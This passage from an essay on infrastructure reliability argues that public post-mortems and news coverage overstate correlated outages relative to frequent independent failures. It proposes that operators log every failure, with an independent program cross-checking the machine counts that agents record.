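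Suppose an operator has a thousand servers, and differences between them put one server out of action for six hours twice a week. That adds up to 624 lost server-hours a year. Suppose a shared fault also stops all thousand servers for three hours once every five years, which averages 600 lost server-hours a year. The two problems take away about the same amount of working time, but only the second is likely to produce a public post-mortem. The second may still do more harm, because it leaves no servers to take over.

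News coverage has a similar bias. Koebler (2026) points out in *BREAKING: Everything* that after several outages in a row, people notice failures they would normally ignore. In November 2026, coverage of the outages came to include a cyberattack on the International Ice Hockey Federation. Counting news reports from that month would therefore make outages seem more numerous and more closely related than they were.

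The benefits of diversity are also easy to miss. When the Reth bug stopped a few computers, most people using Ethereum had no reason to notice. Uniformity leaves even less evidence when it works, because nobody writes a post-mortem about a mistake that a standard configuration prevented. The published reports are good evidence of how a shared fault can spread, but not of how much total damage each kind of failure does.

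An operator can answer that question better from its own records. For every failure, including those that agents repair without alerting staff, it could log how many machines stopped, for how long, and how many others had the same fault without failing. Agents could do most of the logging, but another program should check the number of machines independently, because an agent that misdiagnoses a shared fault would record it as many unrelated ones.
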